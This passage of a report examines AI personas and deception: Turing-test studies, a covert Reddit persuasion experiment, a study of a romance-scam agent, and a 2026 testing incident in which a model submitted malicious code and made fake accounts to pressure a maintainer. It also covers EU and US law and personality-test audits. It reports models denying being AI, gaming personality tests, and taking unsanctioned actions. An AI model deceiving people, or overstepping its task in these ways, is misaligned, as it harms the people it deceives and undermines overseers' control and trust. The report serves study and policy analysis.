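people in each group, where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome. If σ is 20 points on a 100-point scale, detecting an advantage of one point takes 6,400 people per group. If only 40% of that advantage remains after a month, detecting the remainder takes 40,000. Experiments with a few hundred people can find large effects of matching or none, but they can't distinguish a harmless technique from one that moves 1% of a large population.

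## Models that pose as people

A language model can write as an invented person and adjust that character to suit the reader. Someone can use both abilities in the same conversation to deceive a stranger. But models also write fluently, answer at any hour and cost little to run, so a deception might succeed even if the character were dull.

### A shy nineteen-year-old

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether people could tell it apart from a human in a typed conversation. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had interrogators chat with a person and a machine side by side for up to five minutes, then say which was the person. The results cover 1,023 games of this kind, and the 284 participants were psychology students and online workers.

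Every language model received the rules of the game, some recent news and an instruction to convince the interrogator that it was human. In some games it also received the persona of a 19-year-old who likes video games, is a bit nerdy and introverted, and doesn't try very hard to seem human. The table shows how often interrogators chose the machine as the person.

| System | With the persona | Without it |
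|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 21% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | not tested | 23% |

Random guessing would pick the model as the human 50% of the time. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 nearly three times as often as the real person when it was given the persona, but usually picked the real person when it wasn't.

The rest of the prompt stayed much the same, so this is strong evidence that a persona can make a model better at passing for human. It is weaker evidence about personality, because the persona also told the model to keep most replies under five words, leave out full stops and apostrophes, use a little slang and not pretend to know much. When interrogators explained their choices, they mentioned style of language most often.

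Jones and Bergen argue that such tricks can't fully explain the model's wins, because to win a game it has to seem more human than a real person. This is only a partial answer, because a person who types in careful full sentences could lose to a model that drops its apostrophes, whatever temperament either displays. Testing the shy temperament and the sloppy typing separately would show which fooled people.

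Jones and Bergen also chose this persona because it did best of five prompts in an earlier trial. The 73% comes from new games, so the selection didn't inflate it, but an ordinary persona would probably do worse. *Who are you?* (2026) describes a much larger game in which over 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes with either a person or a model playing a character. Players correctly identified the model in 60% of the games against one.

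Most interrogators used an approach that favors a model with a good persona. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Interrogators were most accurate when they said something bizarre to see how the other side would react, or typed a command such as telling the model to ignore its instructions. Using chatbots often or knowing a lot about them made no consistent difference to accuracy.

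### Self-descriptions in German

People did better in a study by Sophie Körner and two colleagues at Mainz University, in which the models weren't playing a character. The researchers collected 140 self-descriptions in German, 70 from people and ten from each of seven models. The texts covered interests, hopes for the future and typical behaviour under stress. Ten human raters judged whether a person or a machine had written each one, and were right 83% of the time. Six chatbots were right 67% of the time on the same task, although the best two, Gemma and Gemini, were about as reliable as the average human rater.

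The 83% is weak evidence of how well people would spot a model that was trying to fool them. Most of the seven models were old (GPT-3.5 and Orca 2, for instance), and the texts were single answers, so raters couldn't ask a follow-up question or watch for a slip. The models were also describing themselves. Raters said they recognized the machines' answers by their length and stilted, technical language, and Jones and Bergen's persona removes both with a few lines of instruction. Interrogators in the Turing test identified the real person 79% of the time against GPT-4o without a persona, which is close to the Mainz figure.

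When the human raters made mistakes, they more often took a machine's text for a person's than the reverse. They also scored the models' texts higher than the human-written ones on every trait they judged, especially emotional stability. A model's usual way of writing may therefore make a good impression even on readers who aren't sure whether a person or a machine wrote the text.

### False witnesses on Reddit

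Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested invented identities on people who didn't know they were being studied. They chose r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with nearly 4 million users, according to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*. Someone posts an opinion there, others argue against it, and the poster awards a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. The researchers could use these deltas to measure success.

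The accounts claimed personal experiences to support their arguments. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* lists accounts posing as a survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. According to Vice's *AI Chatbots Secretly Ran a Mind Control Experiment on Reddit*, the account posing as a survivor claimed to be a man and played down his trauma, and another account claimed that women with protective parents were more vulnerable to domestic violence.

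The model also tailored some replies to the person who had posted, using what a separate bot inferred from that user's profile. Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, notes that the researchers read the replies before posting them. The experiment therefore tested a model with human editors, and a careful propagandist might work the same way.

The technology site The Decoder reports that the bots posted 1,783 comments, or about 15 a day. Replies tailored to the user's characteristics had the highest success rate, 18%, and users didn't notice that they were arguing with a machine. However, according to Administrata's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, a repost of 404 Media's article, Reddit's software shadowbanned 21 of the researchers' 34 accounts, which means that it hid the accounts' posts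 without telling the researchers.

The design's great strength is that the disagreements were real. Participants in a laboratory may say they have changed their minds to please the experimenter, but these users had no such motive. But people who post on r/changemyview have asked strangers to change their view, so the same replies would probably do worse elsewhere. A delta is also a public courtesy given during a discussion, and we can't tell from it what the person thought a month later.

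The experiment can't show how much the false identities contributed. A claim to be a trauma counsellor appeared in the same comment as the argument, and either could have led the reader to award the delta. To separate their effects, the researchers would have had to choose at random whether to include the claim with a given argument. The identities also described biographies rather than personalities, and being a counsellor lends someone authority whether they are outgoing or shy.

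The 18% figure can't be used to measure how much the profiles helped either, since that requires a comparison with the same model's replies written without a profile. The researchers shared only a preliminary write-up, and the university told 404 Media that the results would not be published, so the evidence is likely to stay incomplete.

Nobody on the forum had consented. The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, and the researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, but argued that the topic was important enough to justify it. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, who called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion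 using an offline archive of the same forum, without deceiving anyone. (An archive can't award a delta, though, so that method measures something slightly different.)

The accounts linked to the experiment were soon suspended. Reddit's top lawyer, Ben Lee, said the company was considering legal action, and the University of Zurich began an investigation, as 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports.

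### A week of texting

Many frauds depend on a relationship built over time. In a romance-baiting scam, a stranger befriends or courts someone by text for weeks, then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in such scams, most of them trafficking survivors whom gangs had forced to work in compounds in Southeast Asia. In one operation of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff made first contact and built trust, and senior staff took over to ask for money.

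All 34 gang insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT daily, mainly to translate and polish messages and draft replies. None described a model that ran the whole relationship by itself, so the researchers built one to test whether it could.

Researchers told volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online. Each volunteer texted two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a person and the other was an agent that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for conversation and GPT-4o for summaries and other support. Conversations were platonic. The agent played either a 31-year-old software engineer from Mumbai or a 33-year-old social media consultant from Delhi, whichever was the opposite sex to the volunteer.

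Much of the agent's design was unrelated to its character. It split long replies into several short messages, added small typos, waited a few minutes before answering and went offline at night. If the conversation lapsed, another model assessed whether a friendly message would be welcome. The agent kept track of what the volunteer had said by using summaries of earlier days.

Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished. They gave the agent an average trust score of 3.78 out of 5, compared with 3.31 for the human partner (p = 0.007). On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. About 46% installed it for the agent and 18% for the human.

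In a group of 22, those percentages mean that about ten people said yes to the agent and four to the human. Since everyone received both requests, the right test compares only the people who said yes to one partner and no to the other. With an exact version of that test, the difference is significant (p = 0.03) only if all four people who said yes to the human also said yes to the agent. If one of them refused the agent, p rises to 0.07. The evidence for the trust result is therefore stronger than the evidence for the more famous compliance result.

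The two requests also differed. The human recommended a game, while the agent asked the volunteer to try an app it claimed to have written (Greenberg, 2026, *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans*, WIRED). The researchers wanted to avoid arousing suspicion with identical requests, but many people would try a friend's own app as a favour and not bother with a game. Swapping the requests for half of the volunteers would have controlled for this difference.

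The human partners in Gressel and colleagues' experiment were people from the first author's university who had six hours of training and did the texting as part of their jobs, though Greenberg describes the human partner as an expert in romance scams. The researchers acknowledge that real scammers, who have months of practice and a desperate motive, would probably do better. The experiment shows a model outperforming trained novices, and nobody has yet compared a model with a professional scammer.

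The setting differed from a real scam in other ways. The volunteers had agreed to talk every day, whereas most targets of a scam never answer the first message. Ten people dropped out, for lack of time or interest, which may have left a group that particularly enjoyed texting. And installing an app is a long way from handing over savings. (Unlike the Reddit users, the volunteers had consented to a study. An ethics board approved the deception, and the researchers revealed it at the end and offered to delete people's data.)

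Only one volunteer worked out unaided that a partner was an AI, but when the researchers revealed that one of each volunteer's two partners was a machine, 20 of the 22 picked the right one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, since victims of fraud often see the warning signs only afterwards. A simpler explanation is that the question had become much easier, because choosing between two partners after a week of messages is like a very long Turing test. Guessing would almost never produce 20 correct answers, so the volunteers could tell the agent from a person, but they had no reason to compare their partners until they were asked. When the agent forgot someone's name, apologising for being forgetful was enough to avoid suspicion.

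Some volunteers asked whether they were talking to an AI. One asked whether the partner was using AI to reply, and believed the answer that he was typing between work projects. One sentence in the prompt, telling the model not to reveal that it was an AI, was enough to produce such denials. In a separate test, the researchers put five questions or demands, such as "Are you a bot?", to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, 20 times each, and no model admitted to being an AI.

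Newer models are more honest, but not reliably so. Greenberg reports that ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 admitted to being AIs when someone told them that deceiving people was unethical and demanded a confession. When they were simply asked whether they were AIs, ChatGPT admitted it in fewer than half of the conversations and Claude never did. Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't admit it in either case. A disclosure rule that depends on the model's own answer would therefore be easy to evade.

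Anthropic told Greenberg that Claude Opus 5 had responded appropriately in 97% of the company's simulated romance scams. The researchers replied that those simulations probably include the request for money, which is much easier to recognise than weeks of friendly chat. Their own test supports this. They ran three content filters on 250 artificial conversations from the early stages of a scam, and none of them flagged a conversation for the right reason. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8%, all mistakenly, for example by treating an affectionate joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment.

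### Charm, patience and price

Gressel and colleagues gave the human partners the same instructions as the agent and similar characters to play, so having a persona can't explain why the agent did better. Its attentiveness is a more likely reason. Volunteers sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the agent, and one called it "a very good listener". Few people could always answer within minutes and never get bored. Limiting the agent to the human partner's speed and number of messages would show how much of the extra trust came from its attentiveness.

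Patience overlaps with personality, because people judge someone's kindness partly by how well they listen. The agent's warmth may also have come from the underlying model rather than its persona. Instruction tuning rewards a pleasant manner, and the Mainz raters found the models' texts more emotionally stable than people's even when the models had no persona. A fraudster who wants a model to pose as a sympathetic friend may need to give it little more than a name, a job and a home town.

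The same warmth can make people suspect that they are talking to a model. The volunteer who asked about AI became suspicious because the answers were so nice and caring. The teenage persona in Jones and Bergen's study was subdued and a little dry, which helped GPT-4.5 pass for human but would be an odd choice for winning someone's trust. A persona seems to matter most when it has to hide the model's usual manner, and less when the deceiver wants that manner.

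None of these experiments had a model estimate a target's Big Five traits and then choose a personality to suit them. The gangs sort targets more crudely, looking for people who are lonely, trusting and well off and dropping the rest. One survivor's training covered the Enneagram, a scheme of nine personality types. Another survivor had played a successful woman in the beauty industry, a job chosen because most men wouldn't ask about the details. A model could probably do the sorting, since a chatbot that quietly assesses its user can estimate traits moderately well after 15 messages. It is less clear that this would bring in more money, because personality matching usually adds little to a good generic message.

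Low cost works differently from charm because it allows more attempts. If a gang has a budget *B*, each conversation costs *c* and a share *p* of targets end up trusting the persona, the number who do so is

$$V = \frac{B}{c}\,p$$

Doubling *p* has the same effect as halving *c*. But *p* can't exceed 1, while the cost of running a model could fall to a tenth or a hundredth of what it is now. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for access to a model. Greenberg adds that gangs sometimes collect a ransom for their workers, which gives them another reason not to automate.

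When false identities are easy to create, a deceiver can also use several at once, and they don't need much personality. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a cybersecurity exercise in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, nobody had told the model to deceive anyone, and the maintainer refused the code. The testers had given the model internet access and switched off some safeguards, and faulty instructions made the task look impossible in some runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting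 incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, though not all of these involved false identities. The model may not have believed that its targets were real, but Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise and found that its reasons for doubting this were invalid. They also found that it often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

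## Laws, company rules and the use of personality tests as audits

European law deals with the three risks separately. A ban on harmful manipulation covers personalised persuasion, a duty of disclosure covers models that pose as people, and data protection law covers profiling. Many US states have concentrated on companion chatbots, and AI companies set their own rules for customers. People disagree about how much these measures achieve and whether a personality test is a useful check on a model before release.

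To compare the laws, suppose an online shop's chatbot infers from a customer's nervous messages about a €600 washing machine that they are anxious, and changes its pitch. In the mild version, it explains the free returns policy. In the pushy version, it exaggerates the risk of a flooded kitchen to sell an €80 warranty. In the ruinous version, it frightens the customer into a loan they can't repay.

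### The EU's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act has banned manipulative AI since February 2025, under Article 5(1)(a). Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a guide from Germany's regulator, lists four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially.
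4. This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

A shop could break the ban on manipulation without intending to, for example if its chatbot learned from sales records that frightened customers buy more.

The European Commission's guidelines on the ban describe a system similar to the shop's chatbot. They classify software as manipulative if it secretly infers consumers' emotions and offers them higher-priced products when they are most likely to buy. Analysing emotions with customers' knowledge, to help them, counts as lawful persuasion.

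However, this article bans even secret manipulation only when significant harm is at least reasonably likely. Being manipulated into buying an unnecessary €80 warranty probably wouldn't be significant harm for most people, but taking on a loan they can't repay could be. Under the guidelines, regulators should consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are.

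This threshold is poorly suited to personality matching, which has small effects that add up over large audiences. Regulators can consider the number of people affected, but the guidelines also require a material and significant effect on individuals in each case. A campaign could tip a close election by swaying 1% of voters without crossing that threshold for any of them. A separate EU regulation on political advertising forbids profiling that uses special categories of data, such as health or political opinions, but personality traits are not among them.

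Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, again only where significant harm is likely. The guidelines exclude loneliness because anyone can experience it, and the same reasoning would presumably exclude ordinary anxiety. A customer with a long-term anxiety disorder might be protected as a disabled person. Someone who is only high in neuroticism would have to rely on the general ban, even though a personality profile could reveal that weakness.

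Breaking either ban can cost a company €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the fines are so large, the Commission wants regulators to interpret the bans narrowly.

### The duty to disclose an AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has also required providers to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed other parts of the Act but didn't change this date. Under the Omnibus, providers of older systems had until 2 December 2026 to put machine-readable marks on the text, images, audio and video that those systems generate.

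Guidelines from the European Commission (2026) apply the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI to online shops' chatbots, AI companions and social media bots. An AI agent that negotiates or makes bookings must also disclose whom it is acting for. Providers do not have to tell people they are dealing with an AI if this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person.

The shop's chatbot would therefore normally need a notice in all three versions, but the notice wouldn't have to mention that the chatbot had judged the customer to be anxious. According to an analysis on Mondaq, a separate duty to tell people about emotion recognition applies to systems that use biometric data. That duty would presumably cover a voice assistant that detects a trembling voice, but not a chatbot that only reads typed words.

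The duty also doesn't cover replies that a person has properly reviewed and sent as the main participant in the conversation. Scam workers who polish their messages with ChatGPT therefore fall outside it, though their fraud is still illegal. Systems developed and used solely for scientific research are exempt too. The Commission's example is a study of whether people can tell an AI from a human in conversation. Rules on research ethics and data protection still apply to such studies.

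A notice may not protect people much from persuasion. In experiments, warnings about microtargeting did not remove its advantage, and the European Commission accepts that deceptive techniques may sometimes work despite a notice. A shop therefore can't use disclosure as a defence if its chatbot breaks the ban on manipulation.

### Data protection and consumer law

The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict aspects of a person, such as their health, interests or behaviour. If the shop's chatbot labels an identifiable customer as anxious, that is profiling, even if the label is wrong. The shop has to tell the customer about the profiling and needs a legal basis for it, such as consent or a legitimate interest that the customer's rights don't outweigh.

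Customers can object to profiling for direct marketing at any time, and the company must then stop. It is less clear whether a sales pitch counts as direct marketing when it comes during a conversation the customer started.

Health data have stronger protection, and a shop would usually need explicit consent to use them. Nervousness about a washing machine is probably not health data, but an inferred anxiety disorder probably is. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice interpreted the term broadly in a case about an online pharmacy, ruling that it covered customers' orders for pharmacy-only medicines even if the medicines might be for someone else.

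The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. This would normally cover automatically rejecting a job applicant because of an inferred trait, but not changing a sales pitch. Recruitment software will face further requirements as a high-risk use under the AI Act, but the European Parliament and Council postponed these to 2 December 2027.

Consumer law is more likely than other laws to stop a pushy sales chatbot. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a regulator only has to show that a misleading or aggressive practice is likely to change the average consumer's decision. The European Commission points out that the directive does not require significant harm. Exaggerating the risk of a flood to sell a warranty would be misleading whether or not the chatbot had profiled anyone.

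### Companion chatbot laws in the United States

New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025. According to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), operators must look for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, refer those users to crisis services and regularly remind users that they are talking to an AI. California's SB 243 has imposed similar duties since 1 January 2026, with extra protections for minors. Injured people can sue under California's law, but only New York's Attorney General can enforce the New York law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*.

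Oregon and Washington passed chatbot laws in March 2026 that take effect on 1 January 2027. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) calls them a next generation because they also address how companies design chatbots to keep people engaged. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* lists eleven states with companion chatbot laws by mid-2026. Some states require companions to give minors reminders every three hours, while others require reminders every three hours for adults and every hour for minors.

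These laws would hardly affect the shop. Knobbe Martens' *State Spotlight* says that the New York and California laws target systems that can sustain human-like relationships over many interactions, and California exempts bots used only for customer service. An older California law, in effect since 2019, is more relevant because it forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity to sell them something. The shop could comply by labelling the chatbot and still use the pushy pitch, although general consumer law would apply to any false claims.

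A companion chatbot has more opportunity than a shop to learn what makes someone anxious, because people may confide in it for months. Reminders and crisis referrals don't stop it from using that knowledge. The states have acted mainly out of concern about suicide, self-harm and harm to children. Those problems are more urgent than personality profiling, but they need different rules.

### What AI companies forbid

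AI companies also limit what customers may do with their models. They revise these policies often, so the dates matter.

OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid evaluating or classifying people by their personal traits or social behaviour, including through profiling. They also forbid impersonation, political campaigning and exploiting people's vulnerabilities. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 bars customers from using Claude to target voters or to convince someone that they are talking to a human.

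Google's December 2024 policy is less specific about profiling, but it forbids tracking people without their consent. It also forbids impersonating someone, or claiming that only a human made the content, in order to deceive. Meta's 2025 policy for its Llama 4 models prohibits similar deceptions, as well as inferring private or sensitive information about people without a legal right.

Taken literally, OpenAI's wording would rule out even the mild version of the shop's chatbot, because the chatbot classifies a customer by a personal trait. That is stricter than EU law, which allows profiling under certain conditions. But a policy for customers doesn't restrict the company's own products in the same way. OpenAI can use past chats to choose ads, and Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI to personalise posts and ads in most countries.

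Enforcing a policy is harder than writing one. In tests by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, for example, Google's own assistant profiled strangers on request. Meta has even less control over Llama, because anyone can download it and run it on their own computer.

### Should a model take a personality test before release?

Serapio-García and colleagues present their tests as relevant to responsible AI. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025) reports that they want regulation to make AI systems transparent and prevent misuse. They warn that shaping a chatbot's personality could make it more persuasive. If so, regulators need a way to measure personality, and Serapio-García says developers have neglected the basic principles of measurement. A validated test would provide a common scale for comparing versions of a model or checking how far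 a user can push one towards an extreme.

There is some evidence that personality scores respond to differences in training. Ye and colleagues describe research in which early models such as GPT-3 often scored high on the "Dark Triad" (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy), while modern ones score high on openness and agreeableness. The early scores apparently reflected unfiltered training text. An auditor who saw agreeableness fall sharply after an update would have good reason to investigate.

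Zierahn and colleagues argue that such scores mislead the people who use them to benchmark, compare and govern models. Only 3% of the variation in scores comes from differences between models. If the rest is random noise, an auditor with one score from each of two models would correctly identify the one with the higher underlying level about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

An auditor could reduce the noise by repeating the test. If ρ is the share of variation that comes from real differences between models, the share in an average of *k* scores is

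$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

With ρ = 0.03 and *k* = 100, this rises to 0.76, and the auditor would be right about 84% of the time. So the 3% figure alone doesn't rule out using the tests to compare models. But repetition only reduces random noise. It doesn't separate the four traits that merged into one or remove a habit of giving flattering answers.

Supporters can reply that an audit should test models while they play a character, because that is when they answer most like people, and that this would show how easily someone could give a model a hostile or manipulative manner. But a capable model can play almost any role well. If it scores very low on agreeableness after being told to be disagreeable, that shows only that it can follow an instruction, which is hardly a reason to block its release.

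The more serious objection, which Serapio-García also raises, is that a model with a good score may still behave badly. Kocielnik and colleagues found that most models' Big Five profiles hardly changed when they gave the models different characters. They concluded that instability didn't explain why the scores failed to predict behaviour. More careful testing would therefore not solve the problem.

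*Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* reports large and lasting variability in more than two million responses from 25 open models. This is compatible with the finding that scores are stable, because a model's average can stay the same while its individual answers vary a great deal. Neither finding helps auditors, who can't easily compare unstable scores and can't assume that stable ones are relevant to behaviour.

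*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models* (Jung, 2026) compared 17 models' scores on tests of sexism, racism and morality with how the models behaved in practical tasks. The scores didn't match the behaviour, and some correlations were negative, so an auditor who relied on one of the negatively correlated tests could prefer the worse model. These tests were closer than Big Five tests to what a safety audit would measure, so their failure is a reason to doubt broader questionnaires too.

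A developer could also train a model to pass a personality test. Most models have already learned the standard questionnaires, and some describe themselves more favourably when they recognise a test. A public questionnaire with obvious right answers is therefore a weak safeguard when a company needs a good result to launch its product.

The two sides are closer on more modest uses. In their earlier paper, Zierahn and colleagues accept that personality tests may be useful for describing how a chatbot comes across to users, if someone checks the tests' validity. A company that wants a calm, patient chatbot tutor could use a questionnaire to check quickly whether its prompt works, then read some of the tutor's conversations. The evidence doesn't support using the same score to certify that the tutor is safe.

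### Rating behaviour directly

Zierahn and colleagues' alternative is to test what a model does in particular tasks. An auditor would ask how different styles of response affect the people who work with the model, rather than whether the model is agreeable. Any new test of a model's stable characteristics would have to give similar results over time and across situations, the same standards that Zierahn and colleagues apply to the Big Five.

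For the shop, an auditor could write a few hundred pairs of customer enquiries. In each pair, both customers would want the same washing machine, but one would write anxiously and the other calmly. The auditor would then compare the prices, claims and extras the chatbot offered them. If the chatbot pushed the warranty on 20% of calm customers and 30% of anxious ones, about 300 conversations of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The test wouldn't require a theory of the chatbot's personality, and the transcripts could serve as evidence under consumer law.

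Testing behaviour also has weaknesses. Auditors find only the problems that their scenarios bring out. Anthropic's simulated romance scams, for instance, may have missed the weeks of harmless-looking chat before the request for money. Judging replies is also less precise than adding up questionnaire ratings, and human and model judges agreed only moderately in Contreras's study.

These problems are easier to fix than a questionnaire that measures the wrong thing. An auditor can add scenarios and raters, and even an incomplete set contains examples of the conduct the law is meant to prevent. A questionnaire might still help auditors decide where to look first, if researchers could show that auditors find problems faster with it than by choosing scenarios at random.

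### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

Researchers have tested several technical safeguards, with mixed results, while the effects of the new legal duties are still largely unknown.

| Safeguard | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Warning people that a message targets their personality | Tested; it didn't remove the advantage of targeting |
| Instructing an agent not to profile people | Tested; it had little effect |
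| Filtering the early stages of scam conversations | Tested; none of three filters flagged a conversation for the right reason |
| Removing personal details before a message reaches the chatbot | Tested on 36 messages; about nine in ten still produced a useful answer |
| Monitoring and steering traits through a model's internal activity | Tested on small open models; it detected and reduced several unwanted traits |
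| Using personality questionnaires to approve a model's release | Proposed; existing studies give little reason to expect that scores predict harm |
| Comparing how a chatbot treats anxious and calm customers | Proposed |
| Legally required notices that a chatbot is an AI | In force in the EU and some US states; their effect on manipulation is unknown |

Researchers could fill in part of the last row by surveying users of AI companions in Oregon and Washington before and after 1 January 2027 and comparing the changes with those in states that have no such law. The survey would need to cover what users bought or disclosed at a companion's suggestion, because most people could correctly answer that they were talking to an AI and still have followed its advice.
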